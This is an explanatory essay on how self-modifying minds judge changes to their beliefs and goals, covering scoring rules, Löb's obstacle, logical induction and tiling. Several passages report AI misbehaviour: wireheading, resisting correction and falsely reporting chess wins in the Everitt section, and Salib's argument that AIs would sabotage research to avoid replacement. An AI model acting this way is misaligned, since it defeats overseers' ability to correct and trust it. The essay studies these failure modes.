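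Strictly proper rules are now most commonly assumed in arguments of this kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*. One good reason to prefer them is that under the absolute penalty, a forecaster who thinks rain is 51 per cent likely expects the lowest penalty from announcing that it is certain. The Brier calculation shows why a mind that scores itself this way would leave its credences alone. But a self-modifying mind might be able to rewrite its scoring rule too, and the calculation doesn't show that it would keep using the Brier score.

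A mind that won't change its credences without a reason can still learn from evidence. Suppose the first mind has a barometer that it expects to fall on 60 per cent of mornings. If the barometer falls, the mind's credence in rain will rise to 0.9, and if not, it will drop to 0.4. Before looking, the mind expects its penalty after looking to be 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.24, or 0.15, which is lower than the 0.21 it expects if it doesn't look. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved more generally that, under a strictly proper rule, a mind expects to do best by planning to update on its evidence in the ordinary Bayesian way.

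So a mind of this kind has a reason to refuse drift and accept learning, which answers part of the worry. But its present beliefs also determine what it will learn from a given observation, and the usual test that favors them is narrow. It compares a mind's credences only with other credences about the same propositions, so a mind that has beliefs about rain and none about barometers could pass and still do badly compared with a mind that has beliefs about both. *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory* (2023) considers a stronger test with a wider range of alternatives.

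### A pilot who may be short of oxygen

In the Brier calculation, the mind uses the credence under examination to work out whether to keep it. That seems wrong when the mind has evidence that its own thinking is impaired. David Christensen (2021), in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, gives the example of Amelia, who is flying an unpressurised plane and works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Sitka. She then notices that she is at 11,000 feet, where there is a high risk of hypoxia. This shortage of oxygen impairs people's judgement and often makes them feel particularly well. Amelia is unaffected and her arithmetic is correct, but Christensen argues that she should still become less confident.

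Amelia could tell herself that the readings show enough fuel, that she got this answer, and that the altitude therefore hasn't affected her calculation. Christensen rejects this argument because it relies on the arithmetic that is in doubt. Under the independence requirement that Christensen favors, Amelia must judge how reliable her thinking is without using the reasoning that the evidence calls into question. Someone on the ground with the same readings and no reason for self-doubt could be confident that she has enough fuel.

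The Brier score does not settle what Amelia should do, because it does not specify which probabilities to use when calculating the expected penalty. Suppose that six in ten pilots who reach this conclusion at this altitude are right (an invented figure). Calculated from Amelia's own certainty, the expected penalty is 0 for staying certain and 0.16 for dropping to 0.6, so she should stay certain. Calculated from the pilots' record, it is 0.40 for staying certain and 0.24 for dropping to 0.6, so she should drop. Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018) shows that the standard framework supports the pilot who ignores the altimeter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes other approaches, including rules for what a person's credence should be, given their current credence and their belief that they may be impaired.

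Christensen accepts that self-doubt can make a person's beliefs incoherent. Suppose Amelia is sure of two facts that together imply a third, works out the third in flight, and then sees from the altimeter that her reasoning may be impaired. She should now doubt the third fact but has no new reason to doubt the other two. Her credences then violate the laws of probability, since a conclusion can't be less probable than the combined premises that imply it. Christensen thinks this is still her most rational option, though an imperfect one. If he is right, a mind that insisted on perfect coherence would sometimes have to ignore evidence that it was malfunctioning.

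Following a policy of self-doubt can even lead someone to doubt the policy itself. Christensen imagines Connie, who moves her opinions towards those of the experts and then learns that most experts reject this policy in favor of thinking for oneself. She moves towards their opinion on that too. Lewis's argument would require her to switch policies only if thinking for herself looked more accurate. Connie now believes that it is more rational, but not that it would make her right more often. Christensen concludes that she can keep her adjusted opinions, even though she thinks them irrational.

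Immodesty has a limit, because a record of failed predictions or a disagreement with a competent colleague can give a mind good reason to trust its own conclusions less. Christensen requires people only to respect positive evidence that some of their thinking is unreliable, not to justify all of it from outside. This works when the fault may be confined to one part of a person's thinking, such as Amelia's arithmetic. If she had evidence that all her reasoning was impaired, including her reading of the altimeter, she would have no independent reasoning left to judge that evidence. And a mind like the anti-inductor would treat its past failures as a reason to trust its method more.

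### What self-improvement leaves alone

Self-improvement tends to correct mistakes about physics, but it doesn't change goals or prior probabilities. Arbital calls a goal or a prior a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, because an agent with version X wants to keep X and an agent with version X′ wants to keep X′. Carnap's methods, in which a higher λ makes a mind learn more slowly from evidence, show how far priors resemble goals in this respect. Suppose mind X has λ = 2, mind X′ has λ = 200, and both draw from an urn of red and white balls. After ten draws, nine of them red, X gives the next ball an 83 per cent chance of being red and X′ gives it 52 per cent. Each expects its own estimate to score best and would build successors with its own λ. After 10,000 draws, 9,000 of them red, X is at 90 per cent and X′ is at 89. Their priors still differ, but the difference now hardly affects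 their predictions. A third mind, with infinite λ, would still be at 50 per cent and would still rate itself best.

Minds with different priors need not converge, but this applies to some priors much more than others. Many differences fade as evidence accumulates. The ones that last concern what counts as evidence for what, or situations in which little evidence will ever arrive. Arbital's example of the second kind is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an absurdly large reward and the agent pays because it multiplies the tiny probability of the reward by its enormous size. An agent could learn a great deal of physics and still have this weakness.

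The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that designers need not find the right prior in advance. They could build a system that defers to human judgement, and it might then replace its provisional prior with the one people would endorse after reflection. Yudkowsky answered that this might only move the problem. A system that learned to predict what people approve of might generalise from their choices to a simple rule that works in training and fails in the same rare cases. Christiano's proposal gives the agent an external standard, but it depends on the agent's disposition to defer, which self-modification would have to preserve.

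Armstrong objects in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that revising values until they meet their own standard can make a mistake permanent. The same objection applies to credences. Such a process usually has many possible end points, and reaching one shows only that the end point is stable.

Suppose a mind has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.5 that it will stay dry. These add up to more than 1, and James M. Joyce proved in 1998 that some coherent alternative must then have a better Brier score whether or not it rains. For example, 0.6 and 0.4 lower the total penalty from 0.34 to 0.32 if it rains and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't, so the mind has a reason to change. But if it deletes its belief about dry weather and works it out from the other one, it gets 0.7 and 0.3. If it deletes the belief about rain instead, it gets 0.5 and 0.5. A fault could also set the two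 numbers to 0 and 1. In each case the mind stops there, because it expects its own coherent credences to score better than any alternative.

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that dropping a value doesn't make a morality more consistent, because the result conflicts with the morality the person began with. That is a sensible test, but it uses the original morality as a reference standard, and the process Armstrong describes never compares its results with the original. Armstrong suggests keeping the process from moving too far from its starting point. This would limit the damage from errors along the way, but it would also limit how far the mind could correct errors it started with. Other suggested remedies are to reduce errors along the way, settle most of the values beforehand, and learn to recognise bad end points.

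### When the option to change oneself is harmless

The arguments so far suggest that a mind will keep its current standard if it uses that standard to judge any change to it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a theorem of this kind about goals and actions. At each step, the paper's agent acts and also chooses either the policy that will select its next action or the utility function that this policy will serve. It then receives a percept, such as the state of a chessboard. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is below 1, so later utility counts for less.

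Everitt and colleagues use a running example in which an AI plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. The AI discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future, and they compare three kinds of agent.

A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then. It uses the bug, because afterwards every position on the board will count as perfect. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function but assumes its present policy will always choose its actions. It sees no difference between leaving itself alone and wrecking itself, so it may wreck itself by accident. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it recognizes that the new policy will choose its actions after the change. It doesn't use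 the bug, because it foresees that a player satisfied with any position will play bad chess.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to change their utility functions. Everitt and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but each later version's actions will be as good as the first version's, judged by the original utility function.

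The theorem is about self-endorsement. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also modify itself to stop learning or exploring, if learning would change its goals or exploring would lower its expected utility. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

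The theorem also assumes that modifications change policies or utility functions but never beliefs, and that the agent's predictions of what it will see next don't depend on which modifications it has made. Everitt and colleagues call this mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. That may be fair for a theory of goals, but the worry here is about a mind that can also rewrite its beliefs, and the integrity of such a mind's internals is in dispute.

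### Small errors in choosing

The theorem also requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model and let the agent fall short in four ways:

- It may choose imperfectly, with a policy whose expected utility is up to ε below the best available.
- It may have a utility function that is off by up to ε at each step.
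- It may have beliefs that are off by up to ε in the probability of any set of possible next percepts.
- It may discount the future too heavily, using γ where the correct factor is some larger γ*.

For each fault, they calculate the most attainable value the agent could lose from step t onwards. The examples below use ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, so the most any agent can attain is 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

| Fault | Bound on the loss | Example |
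|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23, all 10 from step 67 |
| Wrong utility function | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at every step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | about 1.65 at every step |
| Wrong discounting | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γᵏ = 1/2 | about 87 out of 100 at every step, if γ* = 0.99 |

Only the first loss grows with time. If the agent's changes to itself will lose δ at step t, that loss counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1. The agent's choice at step 1 can be up to ε worse than the best, so it can lose at most δ = ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t, which grows with t. With the numbers in the table, losing everything from step 67 onwards counts for less than 0.01 at step 1. An agent that is almost perfect by its own measure can therefore change itself in ways that make it useless later. With heavier discounting this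 could happen sooner, at step 9 if γ = 0.5. An agent with the same small fault but no ability to modify itself has no such growing loss.

The other three faults do not get worse, because the agent still chooses perfectly given its beliefs and goals, and so won't make a change that looks bad according to them. These faults can still be large, though. An agent that discounts too heavily can lose most of the attainable value right from the first step.

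These are bounds on the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. In their model the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, nobody corrects it, and it does not explicitly know how large its errors may be. They suspect that more realistic models of error would give similar results over long periods, but leave this for further work. Even so, the result describes one specific way that a mind that judges its successors by its current standard can drift without rejecting that standard, by applying it slightly carelessly to distant consequences.

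Tětek and colleagues keep the assumption that modifications leave beliefs unchanged, so their agent cannot make its beliefs worse by rewriting them. They find that the harm from false beliefs does not grow under this assumption, but that gives little reassurance about an AI whose modifications can change its beliefs.

### Why an AI might decline to improve itself

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do, but a real system that retrained itself might not. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argues that this uncertainty would lead many AIs to refuse to improve themselves. He starts from the standard argument that powerful AI endangers people, which holds that capable systems can have almost any goal, that most goals give them reasons to gather resources and protect themselves, and that nobody knows how to give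 them the right goals reliably. Salib claims that all of this applies equally to an AI that is considering building a better one.

Suppose an AI is trained to make paperclips, and during training it always makes them by bending metal. It may come to care about bending metal rather than about paperclips. If it then trains a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor may discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to care about casting. The successor would be an improvement by the measure used in training, but to the first AI it would be a stronger rival for the same metal.

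Copying the reward doesn't help, because two systems can learn different goals from the same reward. The first AI would have to copy its own learned goals, which in present systems are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can interpret. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys, always with more chests than keys. When they then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. An AI could avoid retraining by copying itself exactly, but if its goal is for this particular AI to bend the most metal, each copy is a competitor.

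Whether an AI refuses to improve itself also depends on the order in which it gains certain abilities. Salib distinguishes three: improving itself, recognising the danger in doing so, and aligning the improved system with its own goals. Salib thinks recognising the danger is the easiest, because the other two seem to require it, and alignment the hardest, because only a small fraction of the ways to build a capable system are safe. If the abilities appear in that order, an AI would understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

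The argument gives reason to doubt that an AI able to rewrite itself would do so, but only for certain kinds of rewriting. Better hardware need not change an AI's goals. Salib accepts that upgrading hardware is a fairly low-risk route, but answers that it would be slow and easy for people to notice, and that thinking much faster might still alter an AI's priorities. Correcting a note in memory is an even smaller change, and an AI that feared retraining might see no danger in it. But a long series of such corrections could also change what the AI believes.

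A more serious difficulty is that an AI may not be able to stay as it is. Salib observes that when people build better models, they are likely to stop running the old ones. An AI that expects this has to choose between a successor that it trains and one that its makers train. If it thinks its own successor has a 30 per cent chance of keeping the AI's goals and its makers' has a 5 per cent chance, it should train its own, even though both would probably be rivals.

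Salib argues instead that the prospect of retirement would give AIs a further reason to obstruct human research. They might corrupt data, plant bugs or damage hardware, and they might coordinate better than people because they could read one another's code or because there would be few of them at first. This would answer the objection. But the original argument required only an AI that could foresee a bad outcome and decline to improve itself, while this one requires AIs that can hold back every laboratory. Without that power, an AI that refuses to improve itself protects its goals only until its makers replace it.

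## Trusting a later version that reasons the same way

The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers an agent that knows what each modification will do. A self-improving AI usually cannot know this, because a successor that thinks faster will reach conclusions that the original has not reached. If the original could work out all of those conclusions in advance, it would have little use for the successor. The original therefore has to judge the successor by how the successor reasons.

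Trusting a successor that reasons exactly as the original does leads to a dilemma about self-trust, which is an agent's confidence that its own conclusions, or those of a successor reasoning the same way, are true. An agent that doubts its beliefs match reality has no reason to copy itself or think longer, since that would only produce more beliefs it would doubt. Now suppose the agent is sure that everything it believes is true, and let Q be the sentence "this agent does not believe Q". If the agent believed Q, it would have a false belief, so it concludes that it does not believe Q. That is what Q states, so the agent now believes Q and has contradicted itself. An agent therefore needs enough self-trust to make thinking worthwhile, but it can't have complete self-trust.

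### Gödel machines and Löb's theorem

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) describes the Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, as a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial according to its utility function. A simple version spends half its time checking pairs of programs and possible proofs that those programs would do better at the machine's task. If it finds a valid proof, it becomes that program. Otherwise, it spends the remaining time on the task.

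In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty for such designs, which they called the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares work through it for a simpler agent that has a default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent acts on a suggestion only if there is a proof, in some formal theory T, that the suggestion's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Anyone who accepts T's theorems can see that this agent never does worse in expectation than its default.

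Suppose the untrusted component now suggests rewriting the agent into a faster successor of the same design. The agent must prove that the successor, too, will do no worse than the default. The natural proof goes like this:

1. The successor either takes the default action or takes another action that T proves to be at least as good. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. If the successor takes the default action, it does exactly as well as the default.
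3. Whatever T proves is true.
4. So if the successor takes another action, that action really is at least as good.

A programmer can simply assume step 3, but the agent reasons in T and would have to prove it there. Write □φ for "T proves φ", where φ is the claim that the successor's action is at least as good as the default. The agent needs T to prove □φ → φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about any theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic:

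if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

In words, a theory can prove "if I prove this, it is true" only about things that it can prove anyway.

Löb's proof uses a sentence ψ that states "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves ψ, it also proves that ψ is provable, and from these two it proves φ. This reasoning can be formalized in T, so T proves that if ψ is provable, φ is provable too. If T also proves □φ → φ, meaning that φ is true if T proves it, then T proves that if ψ is provable, φ is true. This is ψ itself, so T proves ψ, and therefore φ. The argument assumes nothing about φ except that T proves □φ → φ.

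If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that T never proves a contradiction, and Löb's theorem yields Gödel's result that any theory proving its own consistency is inconsistent. The agent has an equivalent problem if T proves that its own proofs about every possible action are correct. T would then prove that every action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst action available.

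So if a theory of this kind proves its own reliability, it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the sentence that all its theorems are true, but a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove that sentence.

The obstacle leaves the agent without a way to endorse a successor that deserves endorsement. If T's theorems are true, the successor will choose well whether or not the agent can prove it.

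An AI could check its successor's proofs one at a time. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers a machine that may perform an action only after verifying some sentence A. The machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the same formal system and reports that it has proved A. From this report, the machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It still has to check every line of the proof, even though the result is already known. The machine has the same problem with its own reasoning if it finds a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A would be astronomically long. Checking proofs also doesn't help with a successor that has not written them yet.

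Gödel machines face the obstacle too, and Fallenstein and Soares find a further problem for them. A Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is better than remaining unchanged, but it cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could "prove" anything, and might by luck approve the best possible policy. So the machine cannot show that any rewrite is strictly better than remaining unchanged.

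This doesn't prove that a Gödel machine would never improve itself. If it could prove that its task-solving part always does better with more time, it could double its speed and give that part the time saved. The obstacle arises when it would spend the extra time looking for further rewrites, because then it has to trust proofs it has not seen. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the obstacle as limiting self-improvement without ruling it out.

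### Successors with weaker axioms

An agent can prove that a successor is trustworthy if the successor reasons from weaker axioms. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ is T₁ plus the assumption that whatever T₁ proves is true. No theory in this list assumes that its own theorems are true, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

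An agent that uses T₂ finds a way to double its speed. It can approve a faster successor that uses T₁, because T₂ includes the assumption that T₁'s theorems are true. For the same reason, the second agent can approve a third, twice as fast again, that uses T₀. The third agent, now four times as fast as the first, finds another way to double its speed, which any programmer would recognise as safe. But T₀ does not include the assumption that its own theorems are true, so the third agent cannot approve a fourth that also uses T₀. It could approve one that reasons only in ordinary arithmetic, since set theory proves that the theorems of arithmetic are true, but this only makes the chain a little longer.

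Yudkowsky compared the strength of an agent's axioms to a telomere, the cap on the end of a chromosome that shortens as cells divide. Fallenstein and Soares note that an agent starting from T₇ can justify seven rewrites this way. Its designers could allow more rewrites by giving it stronger axioms. They could also give it axioms that justify trusting every theory in the list, which would let it choose how many rewrites its first successor has left. But each generation could still prove less than the one before, even though it was supposed to be more capable. People don't seem to give up an axiom whenever they find a better way to think, which suggests that the limit comes from relying on proof.

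### The button that never gets pressed

Fallenstein and Soares also show why an agent should not simply assume that its successors' proofs are correct. In their example, an agent wants somebody to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. Because it assumes that such a proof would be correct, it concludes that the button will get pressed in either case and that it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

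This agent never changes, and it approves of its later self at every step, but it is wrong every time about whether the button will be pressed. Each version is confident only because it relies on the next one's judgement. An agent limited to set theory cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button immediately. The Löbian obstacle therefore also protects it from procrastinating, and anyone who removes the obstacle has to make sure the paradox does not come back.

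Fallenstein avoided the shrinking telomere with an infinite sequence of theories. All their theorems are true, and each theory can trust the next one about certain statements. An agent that moves along this sequence can justify any number of rewrites. The trusted statements must say that something holds at every time, and a computer must be able to check each time separately. "The AI never destroys the world" can take this form, but "Somebody will eventually press the button" cannot, because no finite amount of waiting would show it to be false. So the agent can trust its successors on some questions of safety, but not on promises that something will eventually happen. Fallenstein and Soares think this approach is more promising than the telomere, but still regard the problem as open.

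### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver tries to keep one theory and change what the machine concludes from its proofs. The simplest fix is to let the machine act when it learns that A is provable, as well as when it has proved A. That solves the problem of the assistant. But the machine might prove that "either A is true or A is provable" without proving either half. Intuitively this should be enough, since A is true in both cases, yet neither rule lets the machine act.

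Weaver adds the notion of an assertible sentence, one for which a perfect rational justification exists. The system has a rule for inferring "A is assertible" from A, but no rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It can then prove that all its theorems are assertible. From "either A is true or A is provable", it can conclude that A is assertible, because this follows from either alternative.

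Weaver's system avoids a contradiction because it has no rule for inferring a sentence from the claim that the sentence is assertible. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first rule, which contradicts what L states, so the system concludes that L is false. This means that L is assertible. If the system could then infer L, L would be both true and false. Weaver's system also has to drop the usual assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false.

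The drawback is that the machine can conclude only that A is assertible, not that A is true, and its programmers have to tell it to act on assertibility. Weaver gives them a reason to do so by proving that if the system's starting axioms are sound, it will never prove a false sentence of arithmetic to be assertible. But the machine can't establish that its axioms are sound, so that trust has to come from the programmers.

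### Trust in degrees

People hardly ever prove that their future thinking will be correct. They expect it to be fairly reliable, and perhaps an agent could do the same. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász described a system that gives probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. If P(φ) is the probability it gives to φ, the system obeys the rule that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

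The system therefore knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. Take the sentence "this system gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the probability were below one half, the system would know that and be certain the sentence was true, which would make the probability one. If it were above one half, the system would know that too and be certain the sentence was false, which would make the probability zero. The probability must then be exactly one half, and the system can't tell whether it is below one half.

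This system avoids the contradiction that the sentence Q produced, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it procrastinates in almost the same way as the proof-based agent. It also cannot be run on a computer.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner, called a logical inductor, that a computer could run in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it computes for longer and receives more proofs. By definition, no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from a logical inductor's probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

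Logical inductors do not expect their probabilities to rise or fall on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why this alone is not trust. Suppose a reasoner gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and expects to move later to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The average is 0.5, as it should be. But the reasoner might also think that the true chance will be 0.1 whenever it moves to 0.9, and 0.9 whenever it moves to 0.1. Those true chances also average 0.5, yet such a reasoner would do well to believe the opposite of whatever it later concludes.

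Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors have a stronger property. Suppose a logical inductor currently assigns a low probability to some statement. If it is given that it will later put the statement above 95 per cent, the probability it assigns now will be at least about 95 per cent. In other words, it expects later changes in its beliefs to be made for good reasons.

The inductor adopts its later probabilities as its own, with a sensible exception for cases where the later probability itself settles whether a sentence is true. An example is the sentence "my future probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". Given that this future probability will be exactly 0.5, the inductor assigns the sentence a very low probability, because 0.5 is not below 0.5. Given only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns the sentence a probability of roughly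 0.5.

This construction comes closer than the others to escaping the dilemma about self-trust, but its guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not had time to make them fit together. The theorem also covers only a later self that is the same program after more thinking. It gives the inductor no reason to trust a successor whose code the inductor has rewritten, or itself after someone has tampered with its memory.

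### When tomorrow's opinion is worth trusting

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule, called Reflection, that would have people trust their later opinions in much the same way. Write Cr₀ for a person's credences today and Cr₁ for their credences at some later time. Reflection requires that

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

A mind's credence in A today, conditional on its later having credence r in A, should be r. It follows that today's credence should be the average of the possible later credences, weighted by how likely each one is (*Redesigning quantum theory*, 2026). The mind with the barometer meets this requirement because the weighted average of its two possible later credences in rain is 0.7, the credence it starts with.

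Van Fraassen argued for the rule by showing that anyone who breaks it can be led into certain loss. Suppose Ruth gives even odds that by tomorrow she will be 90 per cent confident of rain on Saturday. She also thinks today that even if she does become that confident, the chance of rain will be only 60 per cent. A bookmaker offers her three bets, each of which she considers fair when she makes it:

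- Today, Ruth sells the bookmaker a ticket for $60 that pays $100 if it rains on Saturday. They agree to cancel the sale unless she is 90 per cent confident tomorrow.
- Today, they also bet $15 on what her confidence will be. Ruth wins if it is 90 per cent and loses otherwise.
- Tomorrow, if she is 90 per cent confident, she buys the ticket back for $90.

If Ruth becomes 90 per cent confident, she loses $30 on the ticket and wins $15 on the side bet. If she doesn't, they cancel the ticket and she loses $15 on the side bet. Either way, she ends up $15 poorer, whatever the weather.

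Reflection still leads to terrible conclusions in some situations. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) collects several examples from other philosophers. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they are about to take it should not become 99 per cent confident now. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti knows that they will eventually forget this dinner and remember only that they have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires them to be 10 per cent confident that they are eating spaghetti, even with the plate in front of them.

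Frank Arntzenius's example is closer to a mind that can edit its own memory. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If the traveller goes by sea, the monks replace the memories of the trip with memories of the mountains. A traveller who goes through the mountains is certain of the route while looking at them, but on arrival will be only 50 per cent confident of it, because the memories would be the same in either case. This happens even though nobody has changed this traveller's memories and the traveller still reasons perfectly well. The monks' ability to rewrite memories is enough to make true ones useless as evidence of the route. A self-modifying mind that keeps no reliable record of its edits would be in the same position.

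Briggs repairs Reflection by limiting it to people who are certain that they will update their beliefs in the proper Bayesian way and that the evidence they update on will be true. With some idealising assumptions, the restricted rule follows from the laws of probability. The drug and the forgotten dinner are not counterexamples to it, because the people in those stories expect to break one of the conditions.

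Hardly anyone is certain of either condition, so Briggs adds a rule for everyone else:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ.

Here Dᵣ measures how far r is likely to be above the credence that the evidence will support. Suppose a magician called Persi will say how a coin landed, and is so persuasive that his listener will believe him completely. The listener is 90 per cent sure that Persi knows the result and thinks he will otherwise guess. If Persi says heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 5 per cent chance that he guessed correctly. So the listener should be 95 per cent confident of heads today, given that they will be certain of it later, and Dᵣ is 0.05. With LSQ, Dᵣ cancels the whole increase caused by the drug, so the person's confidence that they can fly stays where it was.

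According to Briggs, the bookmaker still wins because his bets can expose two different faults. Some bets reveal that a person's credences are incoherent, while others reveal only self-doubt, which is the suspicion that one's own credences are or will become incoherent. Someone who expects to take LSQ can lose money to a bookmaker who knows this, even though their present credences may be perfectly reasonable. They have correctly predicted the fault that costs them money. Like Christensen's pilot, they would be less rational if they ignored the evidence.

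Under Briggs's rule, a self-modifying mind can ask how far its successor's opinions are likely to depart from the evidence, and in which direction. This is a better question than whether to trust the successor completely, but the mind has to estimate the answer from its current beliefs. In one of Briggs's examples, an agnostic is considering a university where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe, and expects to leave it 90 per cent confident that God exists. Whether the agnostic should become more confident now depends on whether they expect the university to improve their judgement or impair it. The same applies to a mind that is considering new standards of evidence.

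### An agent that may not swim

Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that self. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties have no motive to change them, so the properties repeat over time like tiles on a floor. Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, so Demski and colleagues look for tiling theorems about agents that maximise expected utility.

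Demski and colleagues begin with an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, including how to respond to every possible observation. They assume that its success depends only on what it does, not on how it comes to do it. Under that assumption, for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent has already made every decision and has no later self to trust. They want a theorem that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which requires an account of trust to allow for an agent that cannot predict exactly what its successor will do.

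They therefore turn to an agent that makes each choice when it comes up, which can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button on two occasions, and forgets the first press before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does better to press red now, so it gets only $5. An agent like this has a reason to modify itself.

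Demski and colleagues prove that if the agent faces no such traps, it does not strictly prefer to modify itself. They assume that each modification changes only one choice, and that the agent knows how it makes decisions but not necessarily what it will decide. The agent must also know how valuable its later choice will be without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit this is a strong assumption.

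The theorem is also weaker than reflective stability. An agent that never strictly prefers to change itself may still do so when it expects the change to make no difference. If it is sometimes wrong, a series of apparently harmless changes could add up to drift.

Other research studies how an agent could predict itself at all, since its model of the world has to include a reasoner as complicated as the agent. Mathematicians can solve this problem in theory with a device called a reflective oracle. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) defines it as an oracle that takes a program, the data so far and a threshold p, and answers whether the program's probability of producing a 1 next is above or below p. The program can also consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

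Being allowed to answer at random keeps the oracle from contradicting itself. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program is more likely than not to produce a 1, and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program produces a 1 exactly half the time, and both answers are permissible. Such oracles exist mathematically, and a computer can approximate some of them with guesses that eventually settle, though there may be no way to tell when they have. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies them to an agent that predicts its own policy.

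But an agent that can predict itself doesn't necessarily trust itself. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, uses a reflective oracle to describe an agent that plans only one step ahead and treats its later actions as things to predict. This would help, for example, a robot that cleans up nuclear accidents, because radiation in some rooms may corrupt its circuits and make it misbehave. A robot that assumed it controlled its future actions would keep going back into those rooms, planning to behave properly this time, while Wyeth's agent can learn to stay out.

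But suppose the agent wants to swim from one island to another. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If reaching the other island is worth 1 to it, staying is worth 0 and drowning is worth −10 (invented figures), it will jump only when it is more than about 91 per cent sure that it will then swim. If it starts out less sure, it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. An agent that planned the whole trip in advance would jump, but it could not allow for corrupted circuits. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

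This is a practical form of the first half of the original dilemma, because the agent's doubts about itself keep it from getting the evidence that would remove them. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough self-trust would choose almost as well as possible, but has since marked the theorem as broken. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

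### Whether the problem can wait

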